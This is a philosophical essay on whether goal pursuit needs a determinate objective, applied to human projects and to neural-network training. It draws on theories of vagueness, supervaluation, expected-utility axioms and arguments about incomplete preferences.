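# Whether pursuing a goal requires a determinate objective

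## The question and the argument behind it

Something is goal-directed if it behaves so as to bring about some outcome and adjusts when the way there changes. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers all attribute goals to things, but they disagree about how definite a goal must be before anything can count as pursuing it. On a strict view, pursuing a goal requires a determinate objective, one that settles for every possible outcome whether or how well it achieves the goal. On a looser view, something can pursue a goal even if there is no fact about exactly what the goal is. The disagreement hardly matters for a chess player, since the rules define checkmate, but it matters a good deal for natural selection and the training of neural networks, which both seem to be directed at some outcome that is hard to specify precisely.

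Someone who sets out to write a good book may not know how good it needs to be, how long, or by when it must be done. Tenenbaum (2023) raises these questions in *Precis of rational powers in action*, a summary of his book on practical rationality. The writer may also not know whether a solid book next spring would be closer to what she wants than a brilliant one in ten years, and perhaps nothing about her settles the matter. Yet she turns down invitations, rewrites the third chapter, and looks for another publisher when hers goes bankrupt, so she is plainly trying to do something.

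Engineers might train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, to steer a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They run the network, score what it does, and let a fixed rule change the numbers slightly, repeating this perhaps a million times. At first the mouse wanders, but later it heads for the cheese. The puzzle is what the training process, as opposed to the mouse, is aiming at. It could be aiming at a mouse that finds the cheese in these mazes, at one that finds it in any maze, or at a low value of whatever score the engineers chose. Or it could have no aim, because it is only arithmetic.

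### The vocabulary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. AI researchers use the word more broadly, for any system that makes decisions in an environment, and in that sense the simulated mouse is an agent.

A goal is what an agent is trying to bring about, in this case that the mouse gets the cheese. The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes two meanings of the word. The target state is the state of the world that the agent's actions aim at. The success metric is the quantity the agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. For a person, eating an ice cream would be a target state, and the value that the body's reward signal conveys would be a success metric.

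We can test whether the mouse is goal-directed by putting a wall across its usual corridor. If it finds another way round, it has some goal-directedness toward the cheese, but if it repeats its usual left, right, left and runs into the wall, it has only a habit.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. For the mouse, it might assign 1 to the whole cheese, 0.4 to crumbs and 0 to nothing. Because any two numbers can be compared, a utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so a goal that takes this form is determinate.

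A policy is a rule that specifies what a system does in each situation, or the probability of each action, for example "at this junction, go left nine times in ten". A system can have a policy, such as "always turn left", without having a goal.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Their values determine which policy the network computes, so changing the mouse's behaviour means changing them.

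A loss function computes a number from the network's outputs, and the adjustment rule is written to reduce that number. IBM's *What is stochastic gradient descent?* describes the loss as a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are. If the engineers have recordings of good routes, they can set the loss at each junction to −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the recorded turn. The loss is about 0.11 if the network gave that turn a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gave 0.1.

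Reward is a number given in response to what the mouse does, say 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. Training by reward (reinforcement learning) needs no recorded routes because it makes the turns that led to reward more probable. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx points out that theorists want reward both to supply signals for updating an agent and to be what the agent is trying to achieve, and that these two roles are in tension.

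Gradient descent is the most familiar adjustment rule. It calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and moves the parameter a small step downhill: new value = old value − step size × slope. Take a single parameter *w* that sets the probability of turning left at one junction, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), and suppose the recorded turn is left. At *w* = 0 the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The slope is −(1 − *p*), or −0.5, so with a step size of 1 the new *w* is 0.5. The probability rises to 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. A second step brings them to 0.71 and 0.35. Plus' *Stochastic gradient descent* compares the procedure to feeling your way downhill, and warns that you may get stuck in a small dip rather than reach the deepest valley. Real training applies the same kind of calculation, which has no term for cheese, to a great many parameters at once.

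### The argument

With these terms in hand, the case against crediting training with a goal takes three lines.

1. To pursue a goal is to pursue some determinate objective.
2. A training process has no uniquely determined objective.
3. So a training process pursues no goal.

"No uniquely determined objective" does not imply "no determinate objective", because a process with two precise objectives has no unique one and yet satisfies premise 1. So premise 2 has to mean that there are several candidate objectives and no fact makes any of them the process's own.

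On that reading, premise 2 has some support. The same updates are compatible with three different objectives: the loss on the recorded routes, the loss on all the mazes the engineers might have built, and the engineers' hope for a competent mouse.

Researchers also hold views close to Premise 1. The closest in AI safety is in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". It reserves the word "goal" for what a system optimizes for in this sense. In reinforcement learning, the reward hypothesis makes the stronger claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it among the dogmas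 of their field in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, which suggests that it is widespread and that they have doubts about it.

But these supporters of premise 1, or of something close to it, reject premise 2. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters and improve them with respect to some objective. The paper *Subjective functions* (2025) goes further and distinguishes learning from other kinds of change by improvement on an objective function, at least in expectation or in the long run. If that is right, training without an objective would not be learning. To reach the conclusion, one must agree with these supporters that a precise objective is required, but deny that the loss function provides it.

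### The parity reply

Even if the argument gets past this obstacle, it faces a second one. The writer has no uniquely determined objective. If pursuing a goal requires a determinate objective, then she is not pursuing a goal when she sits down to write, which is very hard to believe.

Her case is ordinary. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, call a project a "vague project" if it is not completed at any definite moment, and they think that most of our projects and ends are vague. Baking a cake is one example, since it is vague what counts as an acceptable cake and how long the baking may take. Tenenbaum has since gone further, writing that if you examine your life you will find "nothing but the pursuit of indeterminate ends". If he is even roughly right, the standard that excludes training also excludes most of what people do.

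This is the parity reply, which shows that three claims cannot all be true: that pursuing a goal requires a determinate objective, that people's objectives are often indeterminate, and that people pursue goals in those cases. One could reject the third and say that nobody has ever pursued the goal of writing a good book. But then it would no longer be interesting that training pursues no goal, because training would be in the same position as novelists. That leaves three answers worth taking seriously.

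One response is to deny that human goals are indeterminate. Chappell (2016), in *Do we have Vague Projects?*, a blog post replying to Tenenbaum and Raffman, finds it strange to suppose that anyone aims at some vague level of sufficiency. On his view, someone writing a book has graded preferences, so each improvement in quality counts in favour of a book, and so does each month saved. A cynic who stops caring about quality once the book is good enough for a promotion doesn't have a vague goal either, since she wants the promotion. When a vague word appears in the description of a project, Chappell suggests asking whether it captures the fundamental desire or is just a handy label for a graded interest in something underlying it. He can think of one possible exception, a child on a first flight who badly wants to be inside a cloud.

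I would not lean on this answer too heavily

This answer is not enough to defend premise 1, because preferences can come in degrees and still leave things unsettled. Chappell allows that quality and time may not trade off precisely, and he reasonably says that rough incomparability between two goods does not make either good vague. But if nothing about a writer determines how she ranks the brilliant late book against the solid early one, she still lacks an objective that settles every outcome. Premise 1 would therefore exclude her even if Chappell is right about vagueness. There is also some doubt about whether he is right. *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague* argues that it can be rational to care about some vague things for their own sake. Its example is truth, and a writer's desire for her book to be true is presumably more common than a child's desire to sit in a cloud.

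The opposite answer is to reject premise 1. Tenenbaum holds that a theory of instrumental rationality concerns how efficiently and coherently people pursue their ends, so it should not restrict what those ends are. If it must allow for somebody who would rather see the university destroyed than scratch a finger, it should also allow for somebody whose end is not fully specified. He also shows how such an end can still guide action. Suppose he is baking a cake and keeps stopping to listen to the radio. Plausibly, no single extra millisecond of radio would make the cake unacceptable. Yet at many points he has clearly left himself enough time, and eventually he clearly has not. These clear cases are enough for him to succeed or fail.

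As an account of people, this seems more promising than Chappell's, and it would defeat the three-line argument. But defeating an argument that training has no goal would not show that it has one. Tenenbaum's theory also starts from intentional action, and gradient descent, on any ordinary understanding, does nothing intentionally.

That suggests a third answer, that people have something else which training lacks. Strictly speaking, this answer also abandons premise 1, since it lets the writer have a goal without a determinate objective, but it keeps the conclusion by replacing the premise with a different requirement. That requirement might be a capacity to recognise success. For Tenenbaum and Raffman, writing the book in an acceptable way means writing it so that you are, or should be, satisfied that this is the kind of book you were aiming to write. The writer can look at the finished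 manuscript and make that judgment, whereas gradient descent only computes a slope and takes a step.

Planning is another candidate requirement for having a goal. According to *Two notions of a goal*, reflective agents can take a state as an end in a plan and look for means to it. Humans plausibly do this and fruit flies plausibly do not, although fruit flies learn from reward signals. But the essay also allows that learners without plans can acquire target states. Defenders of this answer therefore have to explain why planning, or judging, is necessary for having any goal at all, and not just for having goals in the way that people do. Otherwise the requirement looks chosen to get the desired result.

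### An agent, a goal, and which goal

Much of the difficulty comes from confusing three questions: whether the training process is an agent, whether it has a goal, and which goal it has. Sometimes a definition causes the confusion. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a common account on which an agent is a decision-making system that follows specific objectives. On that account, anything without a specific objective is by definition not an agent, which settles the matter before any argument is made.

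One can deny that training is an agent and still say that it has an objective. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, treat the learning algorithm as a straightforward optimization procedure and not as an intelligent agent, but they readily assign it an objective. Denying that training acts intentionally would not quite settle whether it is an agent, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it seems that beings incapable of intentional action can exhibit genuine agency.

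Whether something has a goal is also a separate question from whether there is an answer to "which goal?". Hubinger and colleagues observe that a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person designed it to, not because it optimizes for that outcome. The cap has no goal, even though its purpose is clear. By contrast, the writer has a goal, but there may be no complete answer to what it is. The three-line argument infers that there is no goal from the lack of an answer to "which goal?", and only premise 1 justifies that inference. The same inference would fail for a mountain, which exists even though no fact settles which rocks at its foot belong to it. A defender of premise 1 must hold that goals differ from mountains in this respect, perhaps because a goal has to distinguish better outcomes from worse ones and cannot do so if its content is unsettled.

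It is hard to say which goal even a mouse is pursuing. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether it is after this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it now and eat it later, and whether it wants the cheese only to stave off hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of these doubts reflect ignorance, and a test could remove them. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its training equally well. Its behaviour in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors may show which goal it learned. But in other cases there may be no fact for a test to uncover. Only those are cases of indeterminacy, and premise 2 requires them. Even then, it may be settled whether the mouse has succeeded, since reaching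 this piece of cheese achieves both the goal of getting this piece and the goal of getting any cheese.

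## Ways a goal can be indeterminate

Premise 2 of the three-line argument requires that there be no fact about what the goal is. But people call goals unclear for many reasons, and in several of these cases the goal is still determinate.

Suppose your neighbour praises her new car until you want one of the same make, but never names the make. Graff (2003), in *Desires, Scope and Tense*, uses a case like this to argue that you can have a desire about a particular thing without knowing its name. You don't know a fact about your own goal, but you could learn it by looking at the car's badge. Similarly, we may not know someone else's goal, as when a colleague knows exactly which job she is applying for but won't tell anyone.

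Wanting a house, but no particular house, also leaves a lot open. So does Harry's wish, in another of Graff's examples, to meet a United States senator when any senator would do. But "any senator" fully specifies what Harry wants, since every possible meeting either satisfies the wish or doesn't. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, distinguishes this kind of generality from vagueness by inventing words for numbers. One word applies to a number if and only if the number is greater than 15. It covers infinitely many numbers, but its definition decides every case. For another word, Fine stipulates only that it applies to numbers greater than 15 and does not apply to numbers less than 13, so there is no answer to whether it applies to 14. Vagueness, for Fine, is this sort of deficiency in meaning.

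Real house-hunters usually have some of both. They may never have considered whether a houseboat would do, for example. Even Harry's wish to meet a senator has a gap. As Graff points out, he might want to meet somebody who is a senator now or somebody who is a senator when they meet. If he has never thought about the difference, and the senator retires the week before they meet, there may be no fact about whether he got what he wanted.

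The clearest example of a vague boundary is a standard of "enough". Suppose you want to get to a party reasonably early. Arriving ten minutes after it starts is early and arriving three hours after is not, but nothing about you determines the last minute that would count. The book-writer's "good enough" is vague in the same way. Unranked options are different, because the options themselves can be precise. Someone choosing between a week by the sea and a week with an old friend may rank neither above the other and still not think them equally good. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

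When a person's goals conflict, her overall objective can be indeterminate even if each goal is precise. Suppose a woman wants £20,000 in the bank by June and also wants to fly to her sister's wedding in May, which would cost her the £20,000. Her overall objective is unsettled unless she has a firm view about which goal should give way.

Goals also change, but change alone does not make them indeterminate. A student enrols in law school to get rich and three years later wants to defend tenants. He has had two goals, one after the other, and no single goal explains all three years. There may be a month in the middle when no fact settles which of the two he has.

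Finally, the same behaviour can fit several descriptions of the goal, as the mouse's run to the cheese did. Rajcic and Søgaard note that a tennis player who chases every ball could be trying to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it in less than a certain number of minutes. If she eased off at 5–0, that would be evidence about which goal she has. Her goal is indeterminate only if more than one description still fits once we know how she would behave in every other match.

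### Vague words and vague goals

Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara and returned to the subject in 2013, gives a reason to doubt that a goal must be vague whenever the words used to describe it are. If someone says she wants to write "a good book", for example, the vagueness of "good" may not show that her goal is vague.

Suppose Harry wants to eat exactly seventeen bananas. Seventeen is many, so it is true that Harry wants to eat many bananas. He miscounts and eats eighteen. He has eaten many bananas, but none of his desires is satisfied. Graff combines this case with the principle that any situation in which P is true satisfies a desire with exactly the content that P. Eating eighteen bananas did not satisfy any of Harry's desires, so he never had a desire with exactly the content that he eat many bananas. The vague report that he wants to eat many bananas was true because he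 had a more specific desire, which happened to be completely precise.

The same goes for reports that are merely general. David can want to catch a fish without having any desire that a scrawny, diseased guppy would satisfy. Max can hope for a pet for Christmas without having any hope that a flea would fulfil. Graff therefore suggests that "A wants C" is true when A has a desire whose exact content entails C. On this view, if Max hopes for a kitten or a puppy, he hopes for a pet.

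One could reply that the guppy satisfied David's desire even though it disappointed David. Philosophers disagree about such cases, and Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, try to avoid the disagreement by looking at what people are disposed to do. In their example, Millie is eating a cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but the only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. Nothing prevents her from drinking it, but she doesn't. People are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, so if any milk would satisfy Millie's desire, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk. She isn't, so her desire is for milk of certain kinds.

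Millie's report that she wants milk is true but incomplete, since what she wants is fresh milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her with Brigitte, who tells people at a London party that she lives in Paris when she lives just outside the city limits. If pressed, Brigitte has to take back what she said. Millie doesn't have to take anything back if you tell her that she doesn't want milk because she wants fresh milk.

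A harder objection is that Millie wants any milk at all and also wants not to be ill. In that case, she refuses the spoiled milk because the second goal overrides the first, and her refusal is no evidence of how specific the first goal is. Grant and Phillips-Brown think their argument would work just as well if the principle about dispositions held only when other things are equal. But then we need a way to tell when other things are equal, and the spoiled milk case doesn't help much with that. Graff's banana example is clearer because Graff stipulates what Harry wants.

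This gives some support to Chappell's suspicion that vague descriptions are often convenient labels for something more exact, but it doesn't show that they always are. Graff adopts Fine's idea that the same sentence can be a vague report of a precise state of mind or a precise report of a vague one. "The Contessa believes that Don Juan has had many lovers" is true if she believes he has had exactly 682, and also if she believes only that he has had a great many. Likewise, the book-writer's goal could be either precise or vague, even if we describe it vaguely.

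### What would show that a goal is unsettled

How people would respond to various offers is good evidence here as well. Suppose a publisher offers to print the writer's solid manuscript next spring, as it stands. If she would accept and feel that she had done what she set out to do, the solid book meets her goal. If she would refuse and keep working, it probably doesn't. But if she would accept on a cheerful day and refuse on a gloomy one, and no further information or reflection would make her answer stable, there is some reason to think that her goal leaves the case open.

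It is only some reason, because moods can also interfere with a settled goal. A remark of Fine's suggests a better sign. He says that a gap that comes from deficient meaning can be recognized by the fact that a decision can close it by extending the word's meaning without changing it. Something similar seems true of goals. If the writer decides that the solid book will do, she has filled in her goal, whereas if she decides to write a cookbook instead, she has replaced it. Where she could go either way on a question without giving up anything she was already after, her goal had not settled that question.

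Disagreement that survives full information is another kind of evidence for indeterminacy. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, considers the dispute over whether a frog snapping at a fly represents a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. Philosophers can agree on the biology and still disagree about the answer, with no neutral way to find out who is mistaken. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the content is indeterminate. Disagreement alone is weak evidence, since people can be stubborn about settled questions. His case is stronger because the dispute stays within narrow limits, and nobody thinks the frog represents distant objects unrelated to its prey.

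His conclusion does not automatically apply to goals, because he is writing about states that describe the world and expressly sets desires aside. He also argues that human beliefs escape this indeterminacy, because a belief results from many inferences and contributes to many others, which leaves less room for rival interpretations. The same may be true of a goal that someone plans around. A novelist's goal affects which contracts she signs, how she spends her mornings and what she argues about with her editor. Each of these rules out some interpretations, but together they probably would not rule out all but one.

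A more radical possibility is that no goal is indeterminate. Bergman reports that Timothy Williamson thinks vague expressions have precise meanings and we are merely ignorant of them. If this were also true of goals, there would be an exact quality at which the writer's book becomes good enough, and she would never know it. Most philosophers of vagueness have not accepted this view, and it is especially hard to believe about goals, since it is unclear what in the writer's head or habits would fix the exact point. But anyone who does accept it should also reject premise 2 for the writer, and would need a special reason to keep it for training.

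### Some goal, but no particular goal

In a raffle with a hundred tickets and a guaranteed prize, it is certain that somebody will win, but there is nobody who is certain to win. The difference lies in whether "certain" comes before or after "somebody", which philosophers call a difference of scope. The same difference arises for goals:

- It is settled that the system has some goal.
- There is some goal that it is settled the system has.

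The second claim, that there is a particular goal the system is settled to have, implies the first, that it is settled that the system has some goal or other. The first does not imply the second, because it can be settled that the system has a goal without being settled which one. Writing D for "it is settled that", the first claim is D(for some *g*, the system has *g*), and the second is for some *g*, D(the system has *g*).

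We can know that some raffle ticket will win without knowing which, because one ticket will in fact win and we are only ignorant of which one. It is less obvious how an agent could definitely have a goal when no fact determines which goal it is. Fine's theory of vagueness, the best-known version of supervaluation, explains how that could be.

Fine considers the admissible ways of making a vague word completely precise, meaning those that respect what the word already means. For "bald", each would set an exact limit on hair, and none could count a man with a full head of hair as bald. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of drawing the line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If Herbert is a borderline case, "Herbert is bald" is neither true nor false, but "Herbert is bald or he isn't" is true, because wherever we draw the line he falls on one side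 of it. It is also true that for some number *n*, a man with *n* hairs is bald and a man with *n* + 1 hairs is not, since every admissible line has such a number. But the number varies from line to line, so there is no particular *n* for which this is true.

Now apply this to the writer. Suppose that we could score the quality of a book out of 100, and that everything about her leaves exactly three admissible versions of her goal:

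- Version A: a book scoring at least 70, finished within 2 years.
- Version B: a book scoring at least 80, finished within 4 years.
- Version C: a book scoring at least 90, finished within 10 years.

| Outcome | A | B | C | Does she succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 95, takes 1 year | yes | yes | yes | Yes |
| Scores 75, takes 18 months | yes | no | no | Unsettled |
| Scores 85, takes 3 years | no | yes | no | Unsettled |
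| Scores 95, takes 8 years | no | no | yes | Unsettled |
| Scores 75, takes 8 years | no | no | no | No |
| No book | no | no | no | No |

"She has a goal" is true on all three versions, so it is true. "Her goal is version A" is true on one version and false on the other two, so it is neither true nor false, and the same holds for B and C. It is therefore settled that she has a goal, but not which goal she has. Several things about her goal are still settled, because they hold on every version: she wants a book that scores at least 70, she wants it within ten years, and she would have a reason to look for another publisher if hers went bankrupt.

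If a book scores 75 and takes 8 years, it is unsettled whether 75 is good enough, because that score passes only on A. It is also unsettled whether 8 years is soon enough, because that time passes only on C. But it is settled that the book fails to meet the goal, because it doesn't pass both tests on any version. If a book scores 85 and takes 3 years, both parts are again unsettled, but so is whether the book meets the goal, because it passes both tests on B.

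Fine gives a parallel case in which a blob is on the border between pink and red and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of making the two colour words precise lets both apply. He uses the case against theories that add a third value, "indefinite", to true and false and compute a sentence's value from the values of its parts. The parts are indefinite in both sentences, but only the second sentence is false. Similarly, one cannot list a goal's unsettled features separately, because how one is settled can depend on how another is, as with the writer's standards and her deadline.

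A real writer would have far more than three versions, and it may also be vague which versions are admissible. Fine allows for this kind of vagueness. For example, a man with slightly less hair than Herbert may be a borderline case of a borderline case. The writer still has a goal as long as every candidate for the list of admissible versions is a version of a goal, wherever the list ends.

A reader may still find it unsatisfying that "there is some goal" can be true when no particular goal makes it true. Fine answers a similar complaint with an analogy to ambiguity. If John has gone to a river bank but not to a money bank, "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on either meaning of "bank", yet neither half is true on both meanings. We don't usually find that mysterious. The analogy helps somewhat, but in John's case there is a further fact about where he went, which we can state in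 better words, and there may be no better words for the writer's goal.

### Premise 1 on two readings

Premise 1 was that to pursue a goal is to pursue some determinate objective. The word "some" can fall on either side of "settled":

- Weak reading: if it is settled that something pursues a goal, then it is settled that it pursues some determinate objective or other.
- Strong reading: if it is settled that something pursues a goal, then there is a determinate objective that it is settled it pursues.

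The writer satisfies the weak reading because each of the three versions of her goal settles every outcome, so on each she is pursuing a determinate objective. She fails the strong reading because no single version is settled as hers. Since she clearly has a goal, the strong reading is false if her goal is unsettled in roughly this way. A defender could reply that she has a goal only once one version is settled as hers, but that is the claim at issue, and it strangely implies that she first has a goal on the day she turns down the publisher's offer.

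The conclusion of the three-line argument follows only on the strong reading of its first premise. Premise 2 denies that any one objective is settled to be the training process's own, which contradicts the consequent of the strong reading but is compatible with that of the weak reading. The first premise is plausible on the weak reading, but it is implausible on the strong reading that the conclusion requires.

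Fine gives a reason to be cautious about even the weak reading. When you press your hand against your eyes, you "see stars". If "I see many stars" is a vague description of a precise experience, he thinks, then either you see many stars or you don't. If it is a precise description of an experience that is itself vague, the law of excluded middle should fail. The table treated the writer's goal in the first way, as having a precise content on each admissible version. If her goal is vague in itself, it may be wrong to say that she is pursuing some precise objective or other. Premise 1 would then be false on both readings, which would not help the argument.

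The word "goal" is also vague and can be defined more precisely in different ways. The writer has a goal on any reasonable definition. Training might have one if a goal requires only steady adjustment toward some result, and might lack one if a goal requires intention. If both definitions are admissible, it is unsettled whether training has a goal at all, not only which goal it has.

### Indeterminate and empty

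There must be some limit to how unsettled a goal can be, because a goal has to rule out at least one outcome. If someone says her goal is for things to turn out however they turn out, she cannot fail, and nothing she does could count as pursuing it.

Bergman draws the line using a puzzle from Saul Kripke. Suppose that what you mean by a word depends only on going on in the same way as before. Any future use of the word is "the same" as your past uses in some respect, just as some curve can be fitted through any set of points, so nothing would count as a misuse and the word would mean nothing. "Bald" has borderline cases, but it would still be wrong to apply it to a man with a full head of hair, or to an electron. Bergman calls vagueness well-behaved because there are limits on how a vague term can be made precise. The writer's goal is well-behaved in the same sense. Her three versions differ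 a good deal, but the mediocre late book and the missing book are failures under all of them.

A goal can be so indeterminate that no outcome is settled to be a failure. This can happen in two ways. In one, each version of the goal permits everything, as with the goal of letting whatever happens happen. In the other, each version rules something out, but every outcome succeeds on at least one version. Suppose the only admissible versions of a mouse's goal are to end up in the left half of a maze and to end up in the right half. It is settled that the mouse could fail, since on each version half the maze is a failure, but there is no place in the maze where it is settled that the mouse has failed. The possibility of failing somewhere is not enough for the goal to give the mouse a reason to go one way rather than the other, though perhaps one can still say that the mouse has a goal.

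A goal can also look empty when it is not. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every route does equally well, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. The goal of getting cheese still rules out many outcomes, and the mouse fails at it on every route, but this grid is an uninformative test and a different one would be better. They also replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. A goal of ending up in the hole is empty in that world, because nothing the mouse does could count as missing it. The goal would have some content only if the mouse could end up somewhere else, so whether a goal is empty depends on which outcomes we count as possible.

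## Why some hold that a goal must be a precise objective

If a writer can pursue a goal that nothing about her fully determines, then premise 1 of the three-line argument is false on the reading the argument needs. Yet many economists, decision theorists and AI researchers treat a precise objective as the distinguishing feature of anything that pursues goals well. The most mathematically developed of their several reasons comes from economics.

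### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, worked out when someone's risky choices can be described as maximizing a utility function. They considered preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70% chance of a brilliant book next spring and a 30% chance of no book. A lottery's expected utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

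The theorem has four axioms. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets them out while criticising the way AI researchers use results of this kind. In words, they are:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
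- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers a 40% chance of X to a 40% chance of Y, provided that it would get the same thing in the other 60% of cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero and below one.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

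To see where the numbers come from, we can assign them to the writer's options. We give a brilliant book next spring a utility of 1 and no book a utility of 0. We then offer her a choice between a solid book next spring and a gamble that yields either the brilliant book or no book. If she is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the brilliant book, then the solid book has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, and we could double every number and add 3 without changing any of her preferences, much as we can switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. So a determinate objective requires a settled ranking, but the numbers that represent it need not be unique.

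The same procedure can fail for a brilliant book in ten years. Perhaps she prefers it to any gamble with less than a 50% chance of the brilliant book next spring, and prefers the gamble once the chance is above 90%. Between those probabilities, she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent, so the procedure gives no number for the book in ten years. It worked for the solid book only because there was a single probability at which she switched from preferring the book to preferring the gamble, and completeness guarantees such a point.

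The theorem therefore shows that complete preferences amount to a precise objective if they also meet the other three conditions. Since it holds in both directions, it also implies that an agent with incomplete preferences cannot be an expected utility maximizer. But it doesn't address whether agents have complete preferences, or whether they would be worse off without them, so it doesn't show that anyone has a precise objective.

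Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it must take one of any two things it is offered. If it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, it may seem indifferent, but there are two ways of preferring neither. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot you add a dollar to. But someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when you add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. She can choose between them by tossing a coin, but that doesn't make her indifferent.

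Even if people can have such gaps in their preferences, it isn't obvious why they ought not to. The commentary *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) calls the completeness axiom "normatively dubious" and holds that rejecting it allows for rational framing effects, in which the description of the options affects the choice. For example, the writer might take the early book when her agent talks about the mortgage and hold out for the later one when her old teacher talks about posterity. At least one of these choices would normally be a mistake if her preferences were complete, but neither has to be if she has a gap there.

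### The argument from exploitation

The theorem assumes that preferences are complete, so its defenders need another reason to expect completeness. They usually argue that an agent without a consistent utility function can be led into avoidable losses.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* starts with a diner whose preferences go in a circle. The diner prefers mushroom pizza to pineapple, pineapple to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom, and will pay a penny to swap his slice for one he prefers. If he starts with pepperoni, he pays to switch to pineapple, then to mushroom, then back to pepperoni. He ends up with the topping he started with and three pennies fewer, and the cycle can repeat. Yudkowsky notes that any consistent ordering of the toppings would avoid the loss, so the argument doesn't favor a particular topping. He takes the case to be one instance of a large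 family of coherence theorems, which he thinks all point to the same core properties, those of expected utility.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicts that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. On this view, an AI system might start out with an indeterminate goal, but the indeterminacy would be temporary because the system would have a reason to make the goal precise.

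Thornley breaks the argument into steps. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument is then:

1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

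He thinks the first step is false, or at least that none of the theorems people cite for it proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

The diner's case doesn't help here either, because his preferences are circular and so violate transitivity, while the writer's are only incomplete. Showing that incomplete preferences are dangerous requires a different case, which Thornley takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

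Suppose the writer has a contract for her solid book with a £10,000 advance (A). A-minus is the same contract with a £9,900 advance, and B is a fellowship that would let her spend ten years on the brilliant book. She prefers A to A-minus but doesn't rank B against either, because £100 is too little to decide such a large choice. She is then offered a swap of A for B and, if she accepts, a swap of B for A-minus.

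She doesn't prefer A to B or B to A-minus, so she has no objection to swapping A for B and then B for A-minus. If she accepts both swaps, she has the same contract she began with, minus £100, even though she knew about both offers from the start. That is a dominated strategy, since she could have kept A.

### How to avoid the loss

The diner wants every trade he makes, so he can avoid the loss only by acting against his preferences. The writer's preferences permit the loss, but she can refuse either swap without acting against them.

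Thornley therefore suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse, by her own preferences, than one she has already turned down. She turned down A when she gave it up for B, and A-minus is worse than A, so she refuses A-minus and keeps the fellowship. She loses nothing by refusing, because she didn't prefer A-minus to the fellowship.

The policy never forces her to act against her preferences somewhere else. Suppose she turned down A in order to choose between X and Y, and the policy now forbids X because X is worse than A. This would be a problem only if she had to take Y while preferring X to Y. But if A is better than X, and X is better than Y, then by transitivity A is also better than Y. She could have foreseen that both options were worse than A, so she would have kept A and never faced this choice. The same reasoning extends to longer series of choices.

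The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming, and that she can predict her own later choices. Thornley thinks the last two assumptions are harmless. If she lost £100 because she didn't know the second offer was coming, the fault would lie with her lack of information, not her preferences.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, sets a higher standard. An agent can fail by accepting a sure loss, as the writer might, or by passing up a sure gain. To exclude both, his agent compares whole plans. It picks a plan that is acceptable when it chooses and that was not previously worse than any other such plan. He proves that an agent with incomplete preferences that plans this way never ends up with a dominated plan, even under uncertainty. He also shows that a similar rule for planning backwards from the last choice can fail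 without the condition about earlier comparisons.

Some readers may suspect that these rules reintroduce completeness. Once the writer has swapped A for B, she will always refuse A-minus, and anyone who saw only that choice would conclude that she prefers the fellowship to the contract. After enough such choices, perhaps she would be indistinguishable from somebody with complete preferences, and we might as well say that she has them.

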